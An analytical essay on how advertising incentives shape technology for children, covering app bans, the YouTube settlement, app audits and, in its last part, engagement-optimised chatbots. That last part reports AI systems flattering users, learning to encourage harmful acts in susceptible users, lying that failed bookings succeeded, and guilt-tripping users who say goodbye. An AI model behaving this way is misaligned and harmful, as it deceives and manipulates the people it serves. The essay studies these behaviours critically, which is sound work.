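| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$60 |

Suppose an app makes a user $10 a month worse off than if it didn't exist, but she would be $60 a month worse off if she alone left. She would want $50 a month to leave on her own, but would pay up to $10 a month for everyone to leave. An economist who asked only how much she would want to leave on her own would conclude that the app was worth $50 a month to her, even though its existence makes her worse off.

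Zuckerberg's assumption that people use a thing more if it is valuable to them therefore overlooks the disadvantage of being the only one not using it. The student in the example is right to use the app every day, because she would be worse off as the only one without it. But her use doesn't show that she is better off than if the app didn't exist. The same problem affects any estimate of a platform's value based on how much money people would accept to leave it while everyone else stays, including the estimates from the experiment that hid Facebook's ads. Network effects are usually an argument for free services, but here they keep people on the app by making it worse to be off it.

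A subscription wouldn't fix this, because the student would pay up to $50 a month to avoid being left out. Advertising also doesn't predict which products people regret. Haidt and Rausch surveyed Americans aged 18 to 27 and found that 47% wished TikTok had never been created and 34% wished the same of Instagram. Only 15% wished this of YouTube, which is also funded mainly by ads, and 17% wished it of Netflix.

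*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary for policymakers by Bursztyn and colleagues, limits the experiment's finding to the college students tested. A 13-year-old might answer differently. The answers also depended on the students' predictions of what a month without the app would be like. Users were also divided. Over half of active Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, but only a third of active TikTok users said the same about TikTok.

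Still, the trap is a reason for restrictions that cover everyone, which a parent acting alone can't impose. The teenagers in Savanta's study were noticeably more willing to accept limits that applied to all their friends.

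## Does the business model change which technologies get built?

Nearly half of the young Americans Haidt and Rausch surveyed wished TikTok had never been created, but nobody can survey them about the products companies might have made instead. Critics of the business model think many of those products would have been better for children, and that companies passed them over because they would have earned little from ads. This claim concerns the direction of innovation, meaning which kinds of technology get research and investment, rather than how much companies spend.

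### Why companies leave useful things unbuilt

In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that supplements work. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses this comparison to argue that sales are a poor measure of how much good a technology does. He thinks companies are usually better than governments at trying out new methods, but that two biases systematically push them towards the wrong ones. Companies ignore harms and benefits to people who aren't their customers, and they favour products that sell for far more than they cost to make.

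There is good evidence that financial incentives influence research. A 1986 American law protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In the early 1990s, health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and Medicare began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. According to a study that Acemoglu cites, clinical trials of the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely after these changes. Incentives can also steer research in the wrong direction. Because patents last for a fixed term, late-stage cancer treatments are more profitable than early-stage treatment or prevention, and another study found that research has tilted heavily towards late-stage treatments.

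The same problem probably affects software that helps children learn. If a six-year-old learns to read a year earlier, she benefits for several decades, and her teachers and future employers benefit too, but none of them pays the developer.

Suppose a company can build one of two apps, each of which would cost $10 million and reach a million children. One shows short clips, which children watch for 50 minutes a day, 300 days a year. The other is a reading tutor that children use for 10 minutes a day on 200 days, after which they can read and no longer need it. Advertisers pay a tenth of a cent per minute of use for either app.

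| | Clip app | Reading tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Minutes of use per child | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Advertising revenue | $15 million | $2 million |
| **Company's profit** | **$5 million** | **−$8 million** |
| Value to children and everyone else | $20 million | $60 million |
| **Value minus cost** | **$10 million** | **$50 million** |

The company builds the clip app, although the tutor would do five times as much good after costs. This harms nobody, since the clip app is worth more than it costs, but people miss out on the benefits of the tutor.

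To break even on ads, the tutor would have to keep each child using it for 10,000 minutes, five times as long as it takes the child to learn to read. The company could try to reach that total by padding the lessons with prizes and cartoons, and it might still call the product educational.

A fee would help somewhat. If a quarter of the families would pay $45, the company could make $1.25 million in profit on the tutor, but three-quarters of the children would go without it. The basic problem is that the company can't collect most of the value it creates. Advertising is one cause, and a particularly bad one for products that people finish with quickly, but the company would have some trouble under any model that relies on earning money from users.

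### How large could the distortion be?

Acemoglu's model has a fixed number of scientists who divide their time between two technologies. If both have the same profit margin and only the second one harms outsiders, his result simplifies to:

best ratio ÷ actual ratio = (1 − τ)^*k*

The ratio is the amount of the second technology relative to the first. The harm, τ, is a share of what the second technology adds to output. The exponent *k* equals σ/(1 − δσ). Here σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures how much past research in a field helps later research in that field. For example, a company that has spent ten years on ranking will find it easier to improve ranking again than to build its first tutor.

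Based on Acemoglu's estimates, *k* is about 1.2 in health care, 2.8 in industrial automation and nearly 6 in energy. Suppose a technology for holding attention did harm worth 10% of what it added. The best ratio of that technology to its alternative would be 12% below the actual ratio if digital media resembled health care, 26% below if it resembled automation, and about 46% below if it resembled energy. A small harm can therefore cause a large misdirection of research. But his estimates cover only these three industries, so *k* for digital media could fall inside or outside this range.

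The loss to society can be modest even when technology is heavily misdirected. In automation, Acemoglu finds that the best ratio is 18% below the actual one, but the loss is only about 1% of consumption. In health care, cures have much higher profit margins than prevention, and the best ratio of cures to prevention is less than half the actual one. He estimates that loss at 5–6% of health-care consumption. He calls all these results suggestive and asks readers to treat them with "ample caution".

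He also lists causes unrelated to how a company earns money. Researchers may crowd into a topic because it is exciting or good for their reputations. He thinks this has happened in AI, where many researchers most want to build algorithms that match people at human tasks, and so neglect tools that would help people do those tasks better. Even a company with no ads might pass over a reading tutor for this reason.

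Because the model fixes the number of scientists, anything that makes the clip app less profitable must push people towards the tutor. Outside the model, developers can stop making things for children altogether. If advertisers in the example paid 40% less, the clip app would bring in $9 million, less than it cost, and the tutor would bring in only $1.2 million, so the company would build neither.

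### Google's ban on targeted ads in children's games

Something like that price cut happened in 2019. Campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that apps in Google's store were breaking the law on children's data. On 29 May, Google announced that apps aimed at under-13s could no longer carry targeted ads, which use data about individual users, and gave developers until 1 September to comply. Developers could still show other ads, but those usually pay less.

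*Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) used the ban as a natural experiment. It compared 2,917 Android games rated for ages 10 and up, which the ban covered, with 2,917 similar games rated for 13 and up, which were exempt. It followed both groups from a year before the ban's announcement to ten months after.

Before the ban, a game had a 4.8% chance of getting new features in any month. The ban cut this by 0.8 percentage points, or about a sixth. Games under the ban were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to disappear from the store, on a base of about 25%. In a separate comparison of 198 affected developers with 198 others, the chance that an affected developer released a new game in a given month fell from 27% to about 17%, a drop of 36%.

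Lost revenue is the likely reason updates fell. Kircher and Foerderer couldn't see what individual games earned, but updates fell by 29% among games that had collected data identifying their users, and by less, if at all, among games that hadn't. Young developers and those whose games were all affected cut back the most. Developers who also had unaffected games updated those more often.

Kircher and Foerderer estimate that the ban reduced the number of new games in the store by 65,712 a year, which is probably much too high. They assume that all 54,038 developers of children's games would otherwise have released 3.35 games a year each, as the developers in their sample did. That would be about 181,000 games a year, when the store had only about 121,000 children's games in total. Their sample left out neglected and little-used games, so its developers probably released more games than most.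 The estimate also includes new games for any age group. Their estimate of 1,685 lost feature updates over ten months is much smaller, at about one for every 72 children's games.

It's also unclear how much children lost. Kircher and Foerderer measured how many games and updates developers released, but an update might add a better puzzle or a new way to sell coins. Among the games with the most user reviews, the chance of an update rose by about 0.8 points, as much as it fell for the average game. Among the best-rated games, it rose by only about 0.2 points. Kircher and Foerderer suggest that these games faced less competition after the ban, or could charge players instead. If so, the ban moved some effort towards games that people liked, though popular games aren't necessarily good for children.

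The experiment provides almost no evidence about learning apps. Only 0.32% of the observations came from educational games, which Google had already required to follow its rules for families. The main comparison also leaves out games rated for everyone, which younger children are more likely to play. When Kircher and Foerderer included games of every age rating, updates fell by 8.3%, half as much as in the main comparison.

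### YouTube after the settlement

YouTube's case is more informative because the researchers had some measures of quality. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle FTC charges that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From 1 January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on videos made for children. It also switched off comments, notifications of new videos and the option to save videos to a playlist.

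Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in a draft of *COPPAcalypse?*, describe how they studied the effects on 5,066 popular American channels between July 2018 and December 2020. (COPPA is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the law that YouTube was accused of breaking.) They compared channels that made videos for children with channels that didn't. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* gives these results for the children's channels:

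| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% |
| Share of content that was original | −9% |
| Share of videos with captions written by people | −28% |
| Viewers' ratings | −9% |
| Views | −20% |

Together, the first two rows imply that the channels released about a quarter fewer original videos (0.82 × 0.91 = 0.75). The researchers compared each video's transcript with the channel's earlier ones and counted a video as original if at least half of it was new. A compilation of old nursery rhymes would not count as original, though a three-year-old might enjoy it just as much. The change in captions is harder to dismiss as harmless. Written captions cost money, but they contain fewer errors than YouTube's automatic ones, and accurate captions can help children learn to read.

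Ratings are the weakest of these measures. Johnson and colleagues used likes per view, which could fall because the videos got worse or because YouTube got worse at matching them to viewers. More generally, they can't separate the effect of losing personalised ads from that of losing the other features. They think the ads mattered a lot to creators, some of whom had seen their ad prices fall by 60–90% when they tried turning off personalised ads. But views fell by 36% for the smallest quarter of children's channels and hardly changed for the largest quarter, which suggests that losing personal recommendations also played a part.

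After the settlement, channels that had published both children's videos and other videos cut the share made for children by 36%, according to the draft. The settlement also reduced output and views about as much for educational channels as for the rest, though educational videos were the most likely to do children good.

Some viewers may still have been better off. Johnson and colleagues note that a 20% fall in views would normally count as a loss to viewers, but that this is doubtful if watching YouTube is bad for children or hard for them to stop. They don't try to measure what children gained in privacy. The campaigners whose complaint led to the settlement argue in Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that people need to rethink how they make media for children.

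### Less money did not mean better products

When advertising revenue was cut, both developers and video makers produced less for children, and what was still made for YouTube seems to have been worse. This contradicts a simple version of the critics' claim, that advertising crowds out good products and a cut in its revenue should make room for them. Advertising had been paying for some things that children or their parents valued. Similarly, Kircher and Foerderer cite a study in which bloggers wrote better posts when they could earn money from ads.

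Critics are right that advertising revenue affects which products get developed, and the same results support them. Within a year, creators who could choose their audience had turned away from children, and game developers had moved work to titles for older players. In these two cases, the alternative to an advertising-funded product for children was often a product for someone else, so critics are mistaken if they assume that the alternative is a better product for children.

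After each event, a children's game still earned more when a child played longer and saw more ads, which is the feature of advertising that critics most object to. Each ad brought in less, so a developer with a shrinking budget might even have had more reason to add another forced video. Kircher and Foerderer found some signs that developers turned to "rewarded" video ads, which give players something in the game for watching.

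The two rules also made children less profitable than other audiences, rather than making advertising less profitable than other ways of earning money. A video maker could not have escaped a tax on all digital advertising by switching from toddlers to teenagers. Such a tax might have pushed more companies to charge fees, or it might just have shrunk the whole industry. Companies moved a little towards fees even under Google's ban. Johnson and colleagues cite a study that found developers of children's apps raised their prices afterwards.

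Finally, the natural experiments tested a cut in ad prices with no replacement funding. In the example of the two apps, a 40% cut in the ad price leaves children with nothing. If a school system paid $9 per child for the tutor, it would get built even with that cut, and the country would be $50 million better off. The experiments also covered less than a year after the new rules, and a company would have needed longer than that to raise the money for a really good tutor and build it.

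### What the app market offers young children

Audits of children's apps show what the market produces when advertising pays for much of it. *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) examined 135 apps popular with children aged five and under and found advertising in 95% of them, including all the free apps and 88% of the paid ones. Educational apps had about as much advertising as other apps.

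These figures sound worse than they are because the researchers defined advertising very broadly. They counted apps that were built around LEGO characters or asked for a rating in the app store, which is largely how paid apps could qualify. More intrusive advertising was less common, but video ads still interrupted play in 35% of all apps and 54% of free ones. In one jigsaw game, the ads took up about as much time as the puzzles.

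One of the most manipulative examples had little to do with advertisers. In a baking game, a child could cut a cake with a free wooden knife or a metal one that cost money, and the friendly main character kept telling the child how much better the metal knife was. The developer had made the free knife tedious to use in order to sell the metal one. The wooden knife took many strokes to cut the cake, while the metal one, which a researcher bought, took one swipe.

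Nesta's *Could toddler tech help to get more children school ready?* counted 896 apps for children aged five and under in Google's British app store, and all but 249 advertised an educational benefit. But *Learning apps at home prepare children for school* points out that few of the apps on sale have ever been evaluated for quality or effects.

*How educational are “educational” apps for young children?* (Meyer, Zosh and colleagues, 2021) scored such apps on four things that help children learn: whether the child has to think actively, stays engaged with the lesson, finds it meaningful and interacts with other people. Scores were low on all four. Free apps did worse than paid ones, mainly because distracting effects got in the way of the lesson.

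That is probably the most direct evidence that the funding of children's apps is related to their quality, and it fits the example of the padded reading tutor. But it is only a correlation, and developers with more money or better ideas may be the ones who can charge. There were low scores among paid apps, too. If parents can't tell a good tutor from a bad one, a developer gains little by making a good one, whether the app makes money from parents' payments or children's attention.

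A newer audit suggests that Google's rules haven't solved the problem. For *Playful but Persuasive*, Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) chose 20 free apps with at least 50 million downloads each, all with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Two researchers played each app for an hour as a four-year-old might, tapping the brightest thing on the screen and accepting every offer. They found deceptive design in all 20 apps, with a median of 5.5 kinds per app, and extensive advertising in 18. Often the player had to watch an ad to keep playing.

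These were among the most popular free apps in German-speaking countries, five years after Google had banned targeted ads in children's apps. Krahl and colleagues didn't study paid apps, and used different categories from the 2019 audit, so we can't tell whether apps have got better or worse. They also counted each kind of deceptive design only once per app, so a single confusing button counted as much as an ad after every level. But the results fit the idea that the ban made ads less valuable without making developers less dependent on them.

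Poorer children are probably harmed the most. Slides published by the National Academies summarise research that found they played apps with more manipulative design, including features that prolonged play or pushed ads. Their families are more likely to rely on free apps. This weakens the case for free services, at least in children's apps, where the free version is often a worse product.

Better apps are possible. *Digital Compensation?* describes literacy apps from the German research project Learning4Kids, whose designers left out background music, flashing images and pop-ups. Experts rated some of them highly. The researchers built eleven of the twelve literacy apps themselves and didn't depend on them for income. This doesn't show that the market can't produce such apps, but developers who leave out pop-ups give up one way of making money.

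Teachers on YouTube face a milder version of the same pressure. For *Playing “Google’s Game”*, Eschebach, Banovic and McDonald interviewed 12 popular educational YouTubers, who have to balance rigorous teaching against entertainment while finding viewers and making money. Because all 12 succeeded, they can tell us little about lessons that were too dull to find an audience on YouTube.

### AlphaFold, paid for by ads

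The strongest counterexample to the critics' claim is Google's parent, Alphabet, the largest advertising company. It gets most of its revenue from ads, and its research company Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists used to spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. DeepMind and its partners put more than 200 million predicted shapes online for anyone to use, and two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind has also built models that forecast the weather, including hurricane paths. Meta, which depends even more on advertising, gave away its Llama language models for others to run and adapt.

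Advertising money can pay for technology that benefits people who never see the ads, such as AlphaFold. One wouldn't expect a company that invests only where it can collect the returns to fund a free protein database, which brings in no advertising revenue.

A company might do this anyway for several reasons. Alphabet has enough profit to fund risky long-term projects, and famous projects attract scientists who might not come to work on ad auctions. The same methods can be useful elsewhere in the business, and Alphabet has set up a separate company to discover drugs with AI. Meta also lost little by giving away its model, because it makes its money from ads, and a free model hurts rivals that sell access to theirs.

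None of these reasons depends on advertising itself. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 with money from telephone customers. Alphabet and AT&T both had large, secure profits. If those profits are what matters, AlphaFold supports the case for letting some companies get very rich, but it doesn't particularly support funding search engines or feeds with ads.

How much money goes to each kind of work also matters. Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes a breakdown, but the incentives are clear enough. If a better ranking model raised Meta's advertising revenue by 1%, the company would gain almost $2 billion a year. Few projects for schools could earn that much, however good they were. Some of the $2 billion would come from advertisers and viewers who would otherwise have gone to another platform, so Meta's gain would overstate the gain to everyone else.

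People get some benefit from work on ranking and ads, through good recommendations and well-matched ads. The same research can also serve more than one purpose, because a system that predicts which video a child will finish has a lot in common with one that predicts which math problem the child will get wrong. This overlap might make it hard to say which kind of research a given team at a company like Meta was doing.

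Few of the beneficial projects listed are specifically for children. AlphaFold may lead to medicines for them, and better hurricane forecasts protect them along with everyone else. But these projects are weak evidence against the charge that the business model leads companies to neglect products designed for children's benefit.

### The comparison nobody can make

To settle the question, we would need to know what the same engineers would have built over the past twenty years under a different business model. Comparing Meta with Netflix wouldn't settle it, because the companies differ in many ways besides advertising.

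Research on cars suggests that we can partly answer this question by comparing firms that face different incentives, without having to imagine a world where those incentives don't exist. Acemoglu reanalysed data on 3,412 firms in 58 countries from 1986 to 2005. Fuel prices rose more for some firms than for others, depending on where they did business. He estimates that a 1% rise in fuel prices eventually reduced patents for dirty engines by about 1.9% relative to patents for clean ones.

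A similar study of digital companies could start from 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users. This cost some companies much more advertising revenue than others. If the critics are right, the companies that lost the most should have shifted their research towards things people would pay for directly, more than companies that lost little. If they instead did less research, or worked harder to make money from their remaining ads, that would count against the idea that weaker advertising leads to better technology. Johnson and colleagues mention several studies that found Apple's rule affected apps much as Google's ban did, but those studies cover apps and ad prices and don't track what large companies research.

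Each of the obvious measures has problems:

- **Patents** worked well for engines, but companies often keep ranking methods secret, and a patent on a recommender system doesn't reveal whether it will choose videos or maths exercises.
- **Job advertisements** would show changes sooner. A machine-learning engineer could end up in either kind of team, though, so researchers would need to know which team was hiring.
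- **Venture capital** figures show which new companies investors believe in. They would help to test whether investors avoid children's learning, but a shortage of good ideas would look the same as a shortage of willing investors.
- **Research budgets** would be best of all if companies divided them by purpose. Published accounts usually give one total.

Internal records would be more useful than any of these, especially records of proposals that managers rejected and their reasons. The lawsuits against Meta have produced many documents about features the company kept but very few about products it decided not to build. A plaintiff has to show that something harmed her, so she can't sue because a company never built a reading tutor.

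## Are AI chatbots being built to maximise engagement too?

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. If the chatbot's developer rewards engagement, both the tone and the advice can drift towards whatever keeps that person talking.

Developers can favour engagement at several stages of building a chatbot. They first train a language model to predict text and then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If users' thumbs-up ratings count towards the score, the model learns to write replies that people approve of. Developers also test several versions of a model on real users. If they release the version that brings the most people back the next day, they have selected for engagement even if they didn't train any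 version for it.

Product features can also keep people using a chatbot. One that remembers past conversations is more useful, but it is also harder to leave, because a rival product would have none of that history. People can become attached to a persona with a name and a life story, and miss it if they leave. A chatbot can also respond to a goodbye by giving the user a reason to stay.

Most of these have ordinary uses too. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and memory saves users from explaining a nut allergy every time they ask for a recipe. Cases where pleasing users conflicted with serving their interests are more informative.

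### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

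OpenAI scores replies on several things at once, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how changing them could make a chatbot favour flattery without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for likely approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as quality, the honest reply wins by 1.05 to 0.95. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.40 to 1.30.

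OpenAI's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. The company also gave the new version of ChatGPT to a small group of users, who liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

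So users' approval influenced the training, and return visits helped the new version win. Neither account mentions training on time spent. Oddly, the test users liked a model that many people complained about within days, perhaps because compliments are less pleasant once people learn that everyone gets them.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to give testers' doubts more weight when the numbers look good. Its next major model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and one of its goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

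ChatGPT carried no advertising during this period, but return visits still mattered to OpenAI because it wanted subscribers, had to justify a very high valuation to investors, and was competing with Google.

### What models learn from approval

Researchers have produced much worse behaviour than flattery by training models on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed.

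The model behaved well in almost all cases at the start. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot, but the result held without these descriptions.

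It is easy to see why training would lead there. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90%, but lowers it among everyone else from 60% to 20%:

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 40% | 60% | 59.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

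Training favours the last row. A company that tested the new model on a sample of users would see average approval rise by a point and might well release it. Two percent of a billion users is 20 million people.

Williams and colleagues had trouble fixing this. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

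The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used models far smaller than the ones most people talk to.

Competition between models may have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between pairs of drafts, and the researchers trained each model on its winning drafts. In the summary's most striking result, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

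The increase in disinformation was small in absolute terms. One model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same training reduced the other model's share from 7.8% to 5.5%. But disinformation in campaign statements rose for both models, as did misleading sales pitches and posts encouraging harmful behaviour, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. Competing for an audience seems to make models less honest in most cases, though sometimes only slightly.

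The audience in that experiment was a language model. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but El and Zou did not test the other tasks with people.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion chatbots, which companies make for ongoing personal or emotional conversation, depend most on attachment. For De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a language model played the part of a user on six companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. They did this 200 times on each app:

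| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something users would miss if they left. In a few, the chatbot described physically holding the user back.

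Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well. The two worst apps carried ads, but so did Chai, and Replika, which had no ads, had more than twice Chai's rate. Five of the six apps sold subscriptions or other extras. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, sold none and never tried to keep users from leaving. With only six apps, this evidence is suggestive at best.

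The audit also doesn't show that the companies intended any of it. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy because someone wrote them that way. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a tearful farewell without being trained to increase engagement.

Manipulative replies to a goodbye can keep people chatting. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies had smaller effects in the same direction.

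People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. A company that measured only time spent would count all of this as interest.

Participants stayed only an extra minute or so, and they had just met the chatbot. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that tracks cancellations therefore has some reason to drop these tactics.

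### Heavy users and teenagers

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start.

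But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month may have talked to it more for that reason. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

They did randomise the type of chatbot and the topics. People given a chatbot with an expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. For a given amount of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent, though this advantage faded among heavy users. So a design that raised use by about 40% did no clear harm in a month. But average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

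Such people make up a small share of users, but there are many of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Some of them may have been worse off without ChatGPT.

All of these experiments used adults or simulated users, so they can't show whether teenagers are more susceptible. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the American advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, reports that 64% of US teenagers have used a chatbot and 30% use one daily. Only about half of parents know that their teenagers use chatbots.

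A teenager can end up using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion without ever choosing a companion app. Adam Raine, a Californian, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died the following month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI. One death can't show how common such harm is, but it does show that rules covering only products sold as companions can miss it.

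In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with personas that users could befriend, while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. The pause must have reduced engagement, at least for a while. But Meta announced it two months before the New Mexico verdict, so this is another case of the company protecting teenagers while under legal pressure.

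### Who pays for chatbots

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below replies on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers can't influence the replies or read conversations, and that the company does not "optimize for time spent". But if users leave personalisation on, past chats and memories can help determine which ads they see.

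ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $3 billion by early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers. Still, over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $3 billion is at most $3 a year per weekly user, while Meta earns about $55 per daily user.

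ChatGPT's ads are more like search ads than feed ads, because they depend on what the user is asking about. Someone planning a kitchen renovation is worth more to advertisers than someone chatting about her day. But each reply is another place for an ad, so revenue can still grow with use.

OpenAI's rules remove part of that incentive. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, prohibit ads in conversations that show loneliness, grief or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. If the software recognises these conversations reliably, OpenAI earns no advertising revenue from them, however long they last. But they could still make a lonely user more likely to return and see ads in other conversations, such as those about shopping.

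OpenAI also shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies them by the age people give and by a prediction based on signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult could see ads. A child who isn't logged in could also see them, although OpenAI limits ads for logged-out users to ones suitable for all audiences.

Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A longer chat can reveal more about what someone wants to buy, so Meta has a motive to prolong chats even if they contain no ads.

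Kopp surveyed nine companies and concluded that seven, including Meta, Google and Snap, were "confirmed or likely", a broad category, to be showing ads in AI chats or using the chats to target ads elsewhere. More broadly, she argues that AI marketing reaches young people even when nobody targets them. If an advertiser asks only for sales, and the software detects that a joke in teenage slang sells more drinks, it will show the joke to the people who respond, even with no data on their ages. She also warns that children may not recognise an ad when it comes from a chatbot they treat as a friend.

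This is an advocate's case, and its summary focuses more on what the systems can do and what companies gain from them than on measured effects on children. But the point about age is hard to rebut, because a ban on targeting minors doesn't prevent software from finding them by their behaviour.

Critics also expect advertising to change what chatbots say. In Computer Weekly's *Engagement-based advertising models are coming for AI*, Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology predicts that AI ad systems will subtly steer conversations towards products. OpenAI says its ads don't do this, but researchers are working on ways to do it. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which restaurants pay for influence over a chatbot's recommendation. At the highest level of influence,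 the chatbot tells the user that one restaurant is "hands down" the best choice. The system counts users' satisfaction as well as advertisers' gains, partly because pushy replies put people off. But users can be satisfied with a subtle recommendation without knowing that someone paid for it.

### When an ad is worth showing

Some companies have decided against ads. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, remains "strictly ad-free". The paper uses a mathematical model to explain when avoiding ads could be more profitable.

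In the model, each time a non-subscriber asks a question, a company decides whether to attach an ad to the answer. The ad brings in money at once, but an answer without one makes the user more likely to keep coming back and eventually subscribe. The best policy is to show the ad only if it earns more than the future revenue the company gives up by showing it.

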